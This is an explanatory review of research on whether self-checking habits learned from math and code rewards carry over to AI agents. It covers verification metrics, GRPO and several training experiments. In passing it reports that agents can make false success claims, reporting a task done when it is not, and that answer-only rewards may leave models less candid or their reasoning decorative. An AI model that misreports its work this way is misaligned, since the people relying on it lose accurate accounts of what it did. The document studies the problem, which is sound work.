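# Do the self-checking habits that AI models learn in math and code carry over to open-ended agent work?

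## What is self-verification, and what would count as its transfer?

Self-verification is any step a language model takes to find out whether its own work is correct. A model that solves 3x + 5 = 20 and gets x = 5 can confirm the answer by putting 5 back into the equation and seeing that the left side comes to 20. But if a customer-service system built on the same model tells a customer it has issued her refund, the model can't confirm that by rereading the conversation. The system has to query the database that records refunds, and it may not do so.

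Models trained on automatically graded math and code problems often start checking their answers without being asked. This habit may carry over to agent work, so that a model checks the database before telling a customer that a refund was issued. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a hard one to pin down, because "checking" can mean several different abilities and tasks can lack a grader in several different ways.

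### Agents, environments and graders

The refund system is an agent, meaning a language model that works in a loop of actions and observations. The model outputs an action, such as a shell command, a browser click or a call to an API (an interface through which one program makes requests of another). Software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before picking the next action. The shell, the browser and the API are the agent's tools. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans, handles tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and works with little or no human oversight. Checking matters so much here because, without that oversight, quite possibly nobody else is looking for the missing refund.

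The scaffold is the software around the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that combines them with the model, and the prompts and stopping rules are also part of it. A scaffold can tell the model to check its work, and a single line in the prompt about running the tests before finishing may produce a lot of checking that the model would never have started on its own. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

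An agent's trajectory is the full record of its actions and observations on one task. The environment state is the actual condition of the files, databases or applications that the agent acts on. The trajectory may not match this state. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its trajectory by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

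A grader is a program that decides whether the agent did the task correctly. For a refund task, Anthropic describes one grader that checks whether the ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed". Another checks the trajectory to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund within a limit. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, includes graders of the first kind, which check the site's underlying state to confirm that the agent placed an order instead of relying on a confirmation page. Anthropic also counts language-model judges and human experts as graders. For math and code, the narrower sense is the one that matters, because the reward comes from programs with definite rules.

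### Training against a program that scores answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts many problems, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the later training of a family of open language models, introduced the name. The established method took its scores from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to predict which answers people like better. *Tulu 3* replaces the reward model with a verification function that checks the response to a prompt and gives a fixed reward α if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

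In this simple form, the reward depends only on the final answer. If an attempt has probability p of being right, its expected reward is αp, and a check in the middle of the reasoning increases that reward only if it raises p. A model can therefore learn to check its work without being rewarded directly for checking. But it gets no extra reward for a check that leaves the final answer unchanged, even one that might be sensible elsewhere.

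*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of these training methods, states that RLVR applies only where someone can verify the output objectively, and that even there the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality.

The word "code" also covers two kinds of task. Writing a single function that is scored by tests is a self-contained problem, much like a math exercise. Navigating a repository with a shell, editing files and running code is agent work, and training on it is agent training even when tests supply the reward. People hope that self-checking will transfer from the self-contained problems to the agent work.

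### Four steps that can come apart

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates self-verification with an agent that has to write a script that waits until a database is ready and then runs a given command. The agent's first version includes a small parser it wrote itself for the database address. Before finishing, the agent tries an address with an explicit port number, and the database client returns an error saying that no database called "db:5432" exists, because the parser has mistaken the host and port for the database name. The agent replaces the parser with an existing library, tests both the waiting loop and the successful case, and reports that the script works.

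The agent there started a check, detected an error, repaired it and reported the result truthfully. Luo and colleagues built a way to measure the first three of these steps separately. They look for the candidate solution, the first complete version of the work that the agent could submit. They then replay the agent's recorded commands in a fresh environment up to that point and run the official grader on what results, which gives a correctness value y of 1 or 0. Language-model judges read the trajectory and classify the outcome z of the agent's own check as "error", "no error" or "unresolved" (a check that timed out, for instance). Finally the grader scores the state in which the agent left things, which gives a second value, y-final. Three of the resulting rates matter most:

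- Detection rate, Pr(z = error | y = 0): the share of wrong candidates in which the agent's own checks expose an error.
- Pass reliability, Pr(y = 1 | z = no error): the share of candidates passed by the agent's checks that are in fact correct.
- Repair rate, Pr(y-final = 1 | y = 0, z = error): the share of detected errors that the agent goes on to fix.

*CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on building training tasks for coding agents, uses a cruder measure, the number of distinct verification commands that an agent runs after its last edit to the repository. This count shows whether the agent starts checking and how varied its checks are, but not whether they are useful. An agent that runs five irrelevant tests therefore scores higher than one that runs a single relevant test.

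None of these formulas covers the agent's final report. An agent can detect an error, fail to repair it, and still report that the task is complete. Agents do produce false successes, which are reports that a task is complete when the environment state shows it is not.

A model could plausibly carry some of these steps over from equations to refunds but not others. Starting a check is probably the easiest to carry over, since it may be little more than a tendency to write "let me verify this" before finishing. An agent with that tendency might reread its own messages, find them consistent, and stop without ever checking the database. Detecting an error requires the right evidence. In algebra that evidence is already on the page, but an agent has to know which action will get it and spend a step on that action, and may still get a false reading. Repair also differs, because a model can simply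 rewrite a bad line of algebra, while a refund to the wrong card takes a second transaction to undo, if it can be undone.

Truthful reporting differs from the other parts of self-verification because the RLVR reward in its simple form does not directly encourage it. Under the rule in *Tulu 3*, a confident wrong answer and an admission of failure both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than the admission. Such training could make a model better at checking its work but no more candid about its failures, or even less candid.

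### Three meanings of "no grader"

People often distinguish open-ended agent work from math and code by saying it has "no automatic grader." This can mean that the trainer lacks one, that the agent lacks one while working, or that the evaluator lacks one, and the consequences differ a lot between these cases.

The trainer may have no program that can score attempts at the task, in which case RLVR can't use the task directly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, describes agent training in which the reward is harder to verify than the task. According to the survey, verifying such a reward involves checking at least whether the agent's account is faithful to what it executed and whether evidence backs its claims. Transfer would be most useful in this situation, because a developer who can't train self-checking on the task itself has to hope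 that it carries over from tasks a program can score.

In other cases, the trainer and the evaluator have a grader, but the agent has none while it works. The grader inspects the environment state after the agent stops, and the agent never sees the result. Many agent benchmarks work this way, and training can too. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), hidden tests score the agent's changes to a repository, so the trainer has a grader throughout, but the agent must judge for itself when it is done. A model solving a competition math problem is in much the same position, because it isn't told whether its answer is right before it submits it. Math and agent work therefore differ less in whether the model sees a result than in what it must do to check its own work.

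The last possibility is that even the evaluator has no grader. Anthropic points out that research tasks lack the pass-or-fail signal that unit tests give for code. Experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, the sources keep changing, and a market scan and a scientific report call for different standards. Every rate in the list above needs a value for y or y-final, and without a grader someone has to judge that value, using a rubric or a panel of experts. Any mistake in that judgment makes the detection rate less accurate. These rates are much easier to measure on tasks with a hidden grader, but a good result there doesn't necessarily extend to work that no program can grade.

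### What would show transfer

Transfer here means that training on math and code problems causes a change in how a model checks its work on agent tasks. To show it, researchers would train a copy of a model with RLVR only on self-contained math and code problems. They would then give the original and the trained copy the same agent tasks in the same scaffold, and measure starting, detecting, repairing and reporting in both. Measuring the original is essential because it may already check its work to some extent. If it already starts a check nearly every time, training has little room to increase that rate.

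Comparing only how many tasks the two models complete would be much easier but misleading. As an invented example, suppose an agent produces 100 candidate solutions, 60 of them wrong, and its checks catch half of the wrong ones and pass all the right ones. Then 70 candidates pass and 40 of them are correct, a pass reliability of 57%. Now suppose math and code training makes the model a better programmer, so that only 20 candidates are wrong, while its checks still catch half of the wrong ones. Then 90 pass and 80 of them are correct, a pass reliability of 89%. Users would see a large improvement even though the agent was no better at catching its own errors.

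Even the detection rate could be misleading, since the errors a stronger model still makes may be subtler. A better test would give both models the same wrong candidates and compare how they respond. The replay method of Luo and colleagues, which rebuilds the environment up to the moment the candidate is complete, seems well suited to this.

Several studies have parts of this design. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* compares one model, Kimi K2.7 Code, before and after training, and pairs the trajectories on the same tasks. But the training consisted of 1,700 agentic coding tasks, so any change in checking could come directly from practice at agent work. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) keeps the training recipe fixed and varies the training problems and the kind of reward separately, which helps identify what caused an effect. However, it covers only single responses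 and leaves long agent tasks to future work. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares models that were each trained with reinforcement learning in a single domain, such as math or multi-turn tool use. This training setup comes close to meeting the criterion, but in the verification test the model judges a final answer or full chain of reasoning that it is given, and doesn't have to inspect an environment.

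### Why finished products can't settle it

Comparing commercial models on an agent benchmark, say an older model with a newer one known for its reasoning, would be far easier than training models for the experiment, but the results would be hard to interpret because developers train commercial models on agent tasks too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) says that GPT‑5‑Codex was trained with reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks, in part so that it would run tests repeatedly until they pass. If that model checks its work in a repository, the obvious explanation is that OpenAI trained it to, and transfer from math isn't needed to explain it. Choosing a general model over a coding model doesn't help much. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) describes the company's underlying reasoning model as one trained on agentic tasks across software engineering, math,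 research, medicine and computer use.

Outsiders also cannot correct for the training mix, because developers disclose so little about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in two short paragraphs. It mentions "diverse datasets" and says the company's reasoning models learn to "recognize their mistakes" through reinforcement learning, but not whether they learned this on algebra or in shell sessions. The training data section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists a "proprietary mix" of public web text, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by "rigorous post-training". It gives no breakdown by type of task, so readers cannot tell from it whether training included agent work.

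This is normal for the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that training data is among the topics they are most opaque about. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. This overlap is a particular problem for a study of checking because an agent trained on a benchmark's tasks may have learned what the hidden grader tests for, and its well-aimed checks would then look just like good judgment. Only someone with access to the training data can rule that out.

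## What checking habits do models learn from math and code rewards?

Experiments in which researchers trained small open models suggest that rewarding right answers can teach a model to check its work, if it already does so occasionally. But many of the checks that trained models write have little effect on their answers.

### How a reward for the answer reinforces a check

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the RLVR algorithm with which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 models. It treats each training problem in the same way:

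1. The model writes several attempts, say eight. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The grader gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group by computing an advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that the words of an attempt with a positive advantage become more likely, and the words of an attempt with a negative advantage less likely.

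Suppose four of the eight attempts include a check and three of those are right, while two of the four without a check are right. The mean reward is 0.625, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The advantages add up to roughly +1 for the attempts with a check and roughly −1 for those without, so the update makes checking more likely, even though the grader scores only the answer. If all eight attempts had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

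One group of eight is mostly noise. Over thousands of groups, what matters is whether attempts with a check are right more often than attempts without one, and that depends on how good the first drafts are. Take a check that finds half of all errors, repairs 80% of the errors it finds, and spoils 2% of the drafts that were right:

| | Drafts 60% right | Drafts 98% right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts repaired | +16.0 points | +0.8 points |
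| Right drafts spoiled | −1.2 points | −1.96 points |
| Accuracy after the check | 74.8% | 96.8% |

The reward reinforces the check in the first case and discourages it in the second. Suppose a share q of drafts is right, and the check detects a share d of the wrong drafts, repairs a share r of those it detects, and spoils a share s of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by (1 − q)·d·r − q·s. With the numbers above, the gain disappears once about 95% of drafts are right. As a model gets better at its training problems, it may therefore gain less accuracy from checking its drafts.

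These rates are invented, but Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues measured real ones in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). They prompted five already trained models to review their own answers, without tools or feedback on whether they were right. One test was SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on SAT rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from a harder reasoning benchmark, the same model corrected its answers to 12.75% of all questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%, more than a third of those it had originally answered correctly.

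The spoiling rate can matter more than the quality of the drafts. Gemini 3 Pro Preview started at 97% on SAT, above the break-even point in the invented example, and still improved to 100% because its second look spoiled no correct answers. The experiment involved no training, so it can't show what effect a reward would have at these rates. But it does suggest that a reward would reinforce checking most on problems with easy, reliable checks, which are common in math and code.

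The fourth step of GRPO raises the probability of everything in a successful attempt, including words that did not contribute to the answer. Suppose a model tends to write "let me double-check" after drafts that came easily, and those drafts are right more often than the others. The phrase will then become more likely even if checking never fixed an error. As long as the reward ignores length, a useless check does not lower it.

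### Was the habit there before the reward?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) popularized the idea that math and code rewards produce self-checking. The relevant model is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an intermediate model that DeepSeek trained by applying GRPO directly to its V3 base model, with no earlier training on worked examples, according to the current version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Rules determined the rewards by matching answers, running code and checking the format of the response. The model's long reasoning came to include an "aha moment", which *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes as the point where a model begins to verify its own solution.

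R1-Zero is better evidence of what rewards teach than the finished R1, because R1's checks could come from the examples it was trained on before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek collected thousands of these examples, which showed a more conversational thinking process, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Although checking appeared during R1-Zero's training, the reward may have created the habit or only strengthened one that the base model already had.

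Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this in two much smaller base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models played Countdown, which involves combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at it and received identical training with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

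The two models differed before training began. Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to label four behaviors in their output, including verification and backtracking (dropping an approach that fails). The untrained Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama, and more often than even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful attempts, so there is little to amplify in a model that hardly ever checks its work.

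To test this, they trained Llama before reinforcement learning on Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed the missing behaviors. Llama then improved as much as Qwen. When they replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so the extra length alone didn't explain the improvement. Solutions that ended in wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, as long as they contained the checking and backtracking. When the examples mixed all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking, while the other two, which involve planning, faded.

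This is good evidence that the reward strengthens some of a model's existing habits rather than creating new ones, at least in small models on one game. It is weaker evidence about the quality of checking, because the labels describe only how the text looks. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked, so a count of visible checks would have fallen even though the model was still testing its answers.

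### How often visible checks change the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a model keeps reasoning after its first answer. They took 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems. A language model marked every line that stated a possible answer, and a program graded each one. They counted the reasoning between two successive answers as a reflection, which could correct a wrong answer, replace a right answer with a wrong one, or leave correctness unchanged.

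Over 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, whether right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how well the checks work, because many reflections follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. A fairer measure is how often a wrong answer is followed by a right one at the next try. Kang and colleagues report rates between 3.6% and 5.9% for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that they had trained on reasoning examples. These rates are far below the 40% of wrong drafts that the check repaired in the worked example above, although a model may reflect several times on one problem.

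Reasoning past its first answer made Qwen3-8B slightly more accurate. When Kang and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning at that answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The largest loss, 5.8 points, was on the 2025 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, where the model's accuracy was lowest. This is expected, since less accurate first answers leave more errors to correct. Yet the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would help most.

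Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The first answers of the 7-billion-parameter model improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of its reflections grew by 0.1. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Most of the measured gain therefore came from better first answers, but the reward may teach more checking than this comparison measures. Both models had already learned from long reasoning examples full of reflection, so the comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning does for a model without the habit. The method also counts only what comes after the first full answer as reflection, so if a model catches a slip halfway through its derivation, the gain is counted as a better first answer.

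Zhao and colleagues try to measure how much each step in a model's reasoning affects its final answer. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how far the model's confidence in that answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the answer needs the step, and once with the earlier steps also altered, to test whether the step can produce the answer by itself. The step's True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two shifts. They call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moves confidence by at most half a percentage point on average.

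On a standard set of math problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the reasoning of one recent model, Qwen3.6-35B, and about 35% of that of another, Kimi-K2.6. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one case, Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers earlier in the reasoning and left a correct self-check in place, and the model gave the wrong answer despite the check. This is more serious than a low score alone. A check that confirms a right answer will often score low simply because it agrees with the steps around it, and it might still have caught an error. That explanation doesn't apply when the check has the right number and the model doesn't use it.

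The same doubt applies to whole chains of reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and tracked two measures:

- Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) shows whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p(k) of the answer it would eventually have given. CIR is the average over all k of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p(k) and the probability after the full reasoning, a measure of distance that is zero when the two are equal. A CIR near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it started reasoning.
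- Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) shows whether someone else could follow it. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask a second model what the answer is, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if both replies agree and 0 if they don't.

Accuracy generally rose with training, yet CIR fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason on many of the puzzles, so they trained it again to answer directly. Direct answering did about as well as training with reasoning on puzzles where both measures had ended up low, but much worse where either was high.

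Countdown was among the puzzles on which CIR rose, so the checking that Gandhi and colleagues saw probably influenced the answers. The puzzles with scores near zero were mostly tasks such as rotating a matrix or counting bits. On eight of those, a little supervised training on worked explanations before RLVR raised both measures, and 64 examples were enough for a large effect. Priming had a similar effect on Llama. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also worked, but the reward then no longer depends on the answer alone.

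Sometimes the visible reasoning disappears altogether. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, used GRPO with eight attempts per problem to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. The model was rewarded only for the final number, and after a few updates it stopped writing out its reasoning. Its answers became more consistent, but it remained poor at naming the sequence itself, and simple features of the list predicted its answers fairly well. On a scheduling task, models trained to give the exact schedule often began with a list of activities that they presented as sorted. The order was exactly right only about 2% of the time, but the schedules that followed were right far more often, so the models can't have produced them from the sorted list.

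### Errors in the model's own text

A model may leave an error in place because it can't recognize it, or because nothing prompts it to look. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two causes by placing the same error, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A grader that the model never sees scores the final answer. The "blind spot" is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy with the error in the model's reply to accuracy with the error in the user's message. It is 0 if the model does equally well in both conditions and 1 if it never recovers from the error in its own reply.

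Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced it by 89.3% without any training. The models could evidently correct most of these errors but needed a cue to start.

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot for errors in their own text, and some handle those errors slightly better than errors in other text. On problems with a planted error, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 56.7% of the time, and the reinforcement-trained DeepSeek-R1 did so 90.8% of the time. Adding the word "Wait" raised V3 to 90.2%, so on these errors it helped about as much as reasoning training did.

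Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this effect. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training data. The typical example had none in ordinary instruction data, compared with 30 in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Supervised training on 5,306 examples from one of those collections reduced the blind spot of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 76%. The model got better at correcting math errors even though more than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with math. The habit of rechecking therefore seems to transfer fairly easily between subjects, at least in written reasoning.

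That seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues, whose models rarely overturned their own wrong answers and got no better at it when more of their training examples contained successful corrections. The results probably differ because the errors were of different kinds. Tsui mostly planted mistakes that a model can correct when a user makes them, while the errors in a model's own finished answer remain despite its best attempt. When Tsui took real errors that models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in use. Reasoning training appears to make models more likely to check their work, but to improve their ability to find errors much less.

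Even a model's tendency to check its work depends on the setting. The Qwen3 models can run in a "thinking" or a "non-thinking" mode, which use the same weights and differ only in the template around the conversation. When an error was planted in its own text, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 89.4% of the time in thinking mode and 4.5% in non-thinking mode. Those weights were trained partly with reinforcement learning, but its effect on checking almost vanished when the format changed. An agent's scaffold changes the format much more, by breaking the work into tool calls and filling the context with their output.

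## Does training on math and code alone improve agents, or their judgment of their own work?

Training on math and code alone has done little for models that could already use tools. In the controlled experiment closest to this question, it left their tool-use scores almost unchanged and made them worse at judging their own reasoning. Other experiments found larger gains on agent tasks, but in models that could barely act as agents beforehand. Those experiments also recorded only task scores, which can rise without any improvement in checking.

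### Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

People who expect transfer mostly assume that a model can learn to check its first draft for errors on any task. Tsui's results give this some support, because training examples that were almost all about other subjects made a Llama model better at correcting math errors.

Training on code may also help agents, because a model that runs a program, reads the error message and rewrites the program is doing on a small scale what an agent does. However, the model gets this feedback only if it can run code during the attempt. In the simplest form of code training, the tests run only after the model has finished.

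The main reason to doubt that self-checking learned in math carries over to agent work is that agents have to get evidence from outside their own text, while math rewards can reinforce checks that involve only rereading and recalculating.

Checks also take more resources in agent work than in written reasoning, where they use only some extra tokens. An agent's check uses up an action, may take minutes, and can disturb what it inspects, as when a test suite writes to a live database. Ignoring the risk of spoiling right drafts, a check is worth making if (1 − q)·d·r·L > c. Here q, d and r are the share of right drafts, the detection rate and the repair rate, as before, while L is the loss from leaving an error in place and c is the loss from the check itself, including the time and resources it uses. Under the simple RLVR reward, L is the same for every problem and c is close to zero, so the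 model gets no practice at deciding to check a $10,000 transfer but not a weather lookup.

Unlike a math solution, an agent's action also has to be checked beforehand if it can't be undone, such as emailing customers. Agent tasks can also lack the clear right answer that a math question has. A request to "clean up" a customer database doesn't specify which duplicate records to merge, so the agent could run every check it has and still miss what the user wanted.

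### Tool-use scores after separate training

The experiment in *To Mix or To Merge* comes closest to a direct test. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 14 million examples in one supervised stage. About 335,000 of these were agent conversations, so the model already had substantial training on agent work. They then trained separate copies with GRPO for 400 steps each, one on about 22,000 math problems, one on about 19,000 programming problems, and one on about 10,000 workplace-assistant tasks that involve tools and several turns.

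The tool-use test was BFCL v3, a version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. A grader scores the calls, but the model doesn't see its verdicts. The table gives these scores and the average scores from a self-judging test.

| Training after the supervised stage | BFCL v3 | Judging from the final answer | Judging from the full reasoning |
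|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.05 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Math | 50.32 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 50.64 | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Agent tasks | 59.14 | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Five domains mixed | 60.74 | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Math and coding training moved the BFCL tool-use score by less than a point, while agent training raised it by nine. Math and coding training did improve performance in their own domains. Math training raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 56.0% to 77.7%, and coding training raised the score on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark, from 55.9% to 65.0%. The researchers attribute the flat tool-use scores to the lack of tool calls and multi-turn exchanges in the math and coding attempts. The coding copy never saw its programs run, so its result is weak evidence about code training with execution feedback.

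Math and coding training did help once the model also had agent training. The researchers merged pairs of copies with Ties-merging, a method that prunes each copy's weight changes, resolves conflicts in sign, and combines them. The agent copy alone scored 59.14 on BFCL. Merging it with the math copy raised the score to 61.46, and merging it with the coding copy raised it to 62.28. Merging it with the copy trained on science questions lowered the score to 58.80, so not every reasoning model helped.

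These gains of two to three points suggest that math and coding training teach something useful to an agent that already knows how to use its tools. That could be checking, or just as well better reasoning about which function to call. BFCL can't distinguish the two because it scores the calls and doesn't record how the model checked them.

### Judging the answer and judging the reasoning

The self-judging test comes closer to measuring self-checking. Each copy solves a problem and then judges whether its own solution is right. In one version it sees only its final answer, and in the other it also sees its full reasoning. The researchers score these judgments against the correct answers on four benchmarks: the 2024 AIME, LiveCodeBench v5, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions such as a length limit.

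Math training raised the average score for judging from the final answer by 5.0 points, but this is weaker evidence of better judgment than it looks. If the score is the share of correct verdicts, which fits the researchers' description, a judge that approves everything scores the same as the share of solutions that are right. In the benchmark results, that share averaged 58.5% before math training and 69.1% after it, so approving everything would have gained more than 10 points, twice the math copy's gain. The coding copy gained 2.1 points, while approving everything would have gained 4.5.

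The fall in judging from the reasoning can't come from this effect, because more right solutions should have made the test easier. For the math copy, it came mainly from subjects other than math:

| Benchmark | Solutions right, before → after math training | Judging from the reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.0 → 77.7 | 91.8 → 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 → 59.6 | 95.7 → 93.7 |
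| GPQA-Diamond | 42.7 → 58.5 | 73.4 → 56.2 |
| IFEval | 79.5 → 80.6 | 72.3 → 64.2 |

The copy trained on math still judged its own math answers very well, but that skill did not carry over to the science questions, where it would have done slightly better by approving every answer.

Agent training had a much better effect. It raised the average score for judging from the reasoning by 7.8 points, while the share of correct solutions rose by only about 3.5 points. The researchers suggest that an agent learns to treat its reasoning as a log it can check because it has to evaluate each tool result before its next step. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how the copy checked its work on agent tasks.

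Training on all five domains together produced nearly the best tool-use score in the table's experiment and by far the worst judge of reasoning. On IFEval, 93.5% of the mixed model's responses were right, but its judging score fell to 27.5. If that score is the share of correct verdicts, at least 66 of every 100 verdicts must have rejected a right response or been unusable. The researchers argue that on instruction-following tasks the judge approves a response because the reasoning states the right plan, even when the output breaks the rule. Such approvals can't explain much of the mixed model's low score, since only 6 or 7 of every 100 responses were wrong. An agent that wrongly rejected its own correct work might issue a refund twice, believing the first one had failed.

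Merging the separately trained copies avoided most of this damage, and the merged model averaged 82.3 when judging from the reasoning. Two ways of combining the same training can therefore produce models that both use tools well but differ greatly in how well they judge, so task scores are a poor guide to how well a model checks its work.

The experiment has serious limits as evidence about agents. It used copies of one small model, and the judging benchmarks gave them no environment to inspect. Each copy also judged its own solutions, so the copies faced different errors. The researchers told the copies to judge, so the scores don't show whether they would have checked their work unprompted.

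*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve a task doesn't bring a matching improvement in verifying its answers, even on that same task. If a model doesn't get much better at checking the problems it practises on, it may have little checking skill to carry over to agent tasks such as handling refunds and databases.

### Math training with a tool

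BFCL scores in *To Mix or To Merge* may have stayed flat because the training included too little practice with tools. Math training can include a tool. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 42,000 math problems and let it run Python as it worked. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. While working, the model could see what its programs printed, but not whether its answer was correct.

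The trained model used the tool to check its work. One problem asked for the smallest prime p whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some positive integer n. The model's first program returned p = 17 and n = 110. The model then ran a second program to confirm that 110⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17², or 289. It gathered this evidence by acting, but the check doesn't rule out a smaller prime. On another problem, the model counted 24 ways to color a grid. It considered testing a small case by hand, dismissed this as tedious, and ran more code, which gave 24 again.

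Shang and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the model checked its work or how often a check found an error. But checking seems to have mattered during training. When the researchers tried to favor attempts with less repetition, performance got worse, and they noticed that their filter also removed attempts in which the model ran similar code on different inputs to verify a result.

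Shang and colleagues first gave the model supervised training that included 165,000 examples of function calls, then trained it on math. Over the math training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 3.3% to 80.6%, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of written science questions, rose from 42.1% to 60.9%. Its score on BFCL v3, which tests function calling, fell from 63.1 to 60.8. The reasoning it learned on math transferred to written science questions but not to general tool use.

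The paper's abstract nevertheless claims strong generalization to agentic tool use, based on the model scoring higher on BFCL than DeepSeek-V3, which got 57.6. But the model's lead over DeepSeek-V3 was larger before the math training than after it, and the results section reports no improvement on tool use.

Rewarding only the final answer didn't stop the model from making errors, even with the tool it trained on. When Shang and colleagues used ordinary GRPO, about 10% of the tool calls in correctly answered attempts still contained errors. An attempt that hits an error and recovers earns the same reward as a clean one. They reduced these errors by generating 32 attempts per problem and keeping 16, favouring clean attempts among the successful ones.

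*Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a more favorable result. Agents trained to use a code interpreter only on math problems carried that tool use over to other reasoning tasks. But they used the same tool throughout, whereas BFCL asks a model to use functions it hasn't practised with. Perhaps a model can apply a familiar tool to a new subject more easily than it can learn to handle new tools from math practice. That would limit how much math training can help the refund agent, which has to get its evidence through a company's own database interface.

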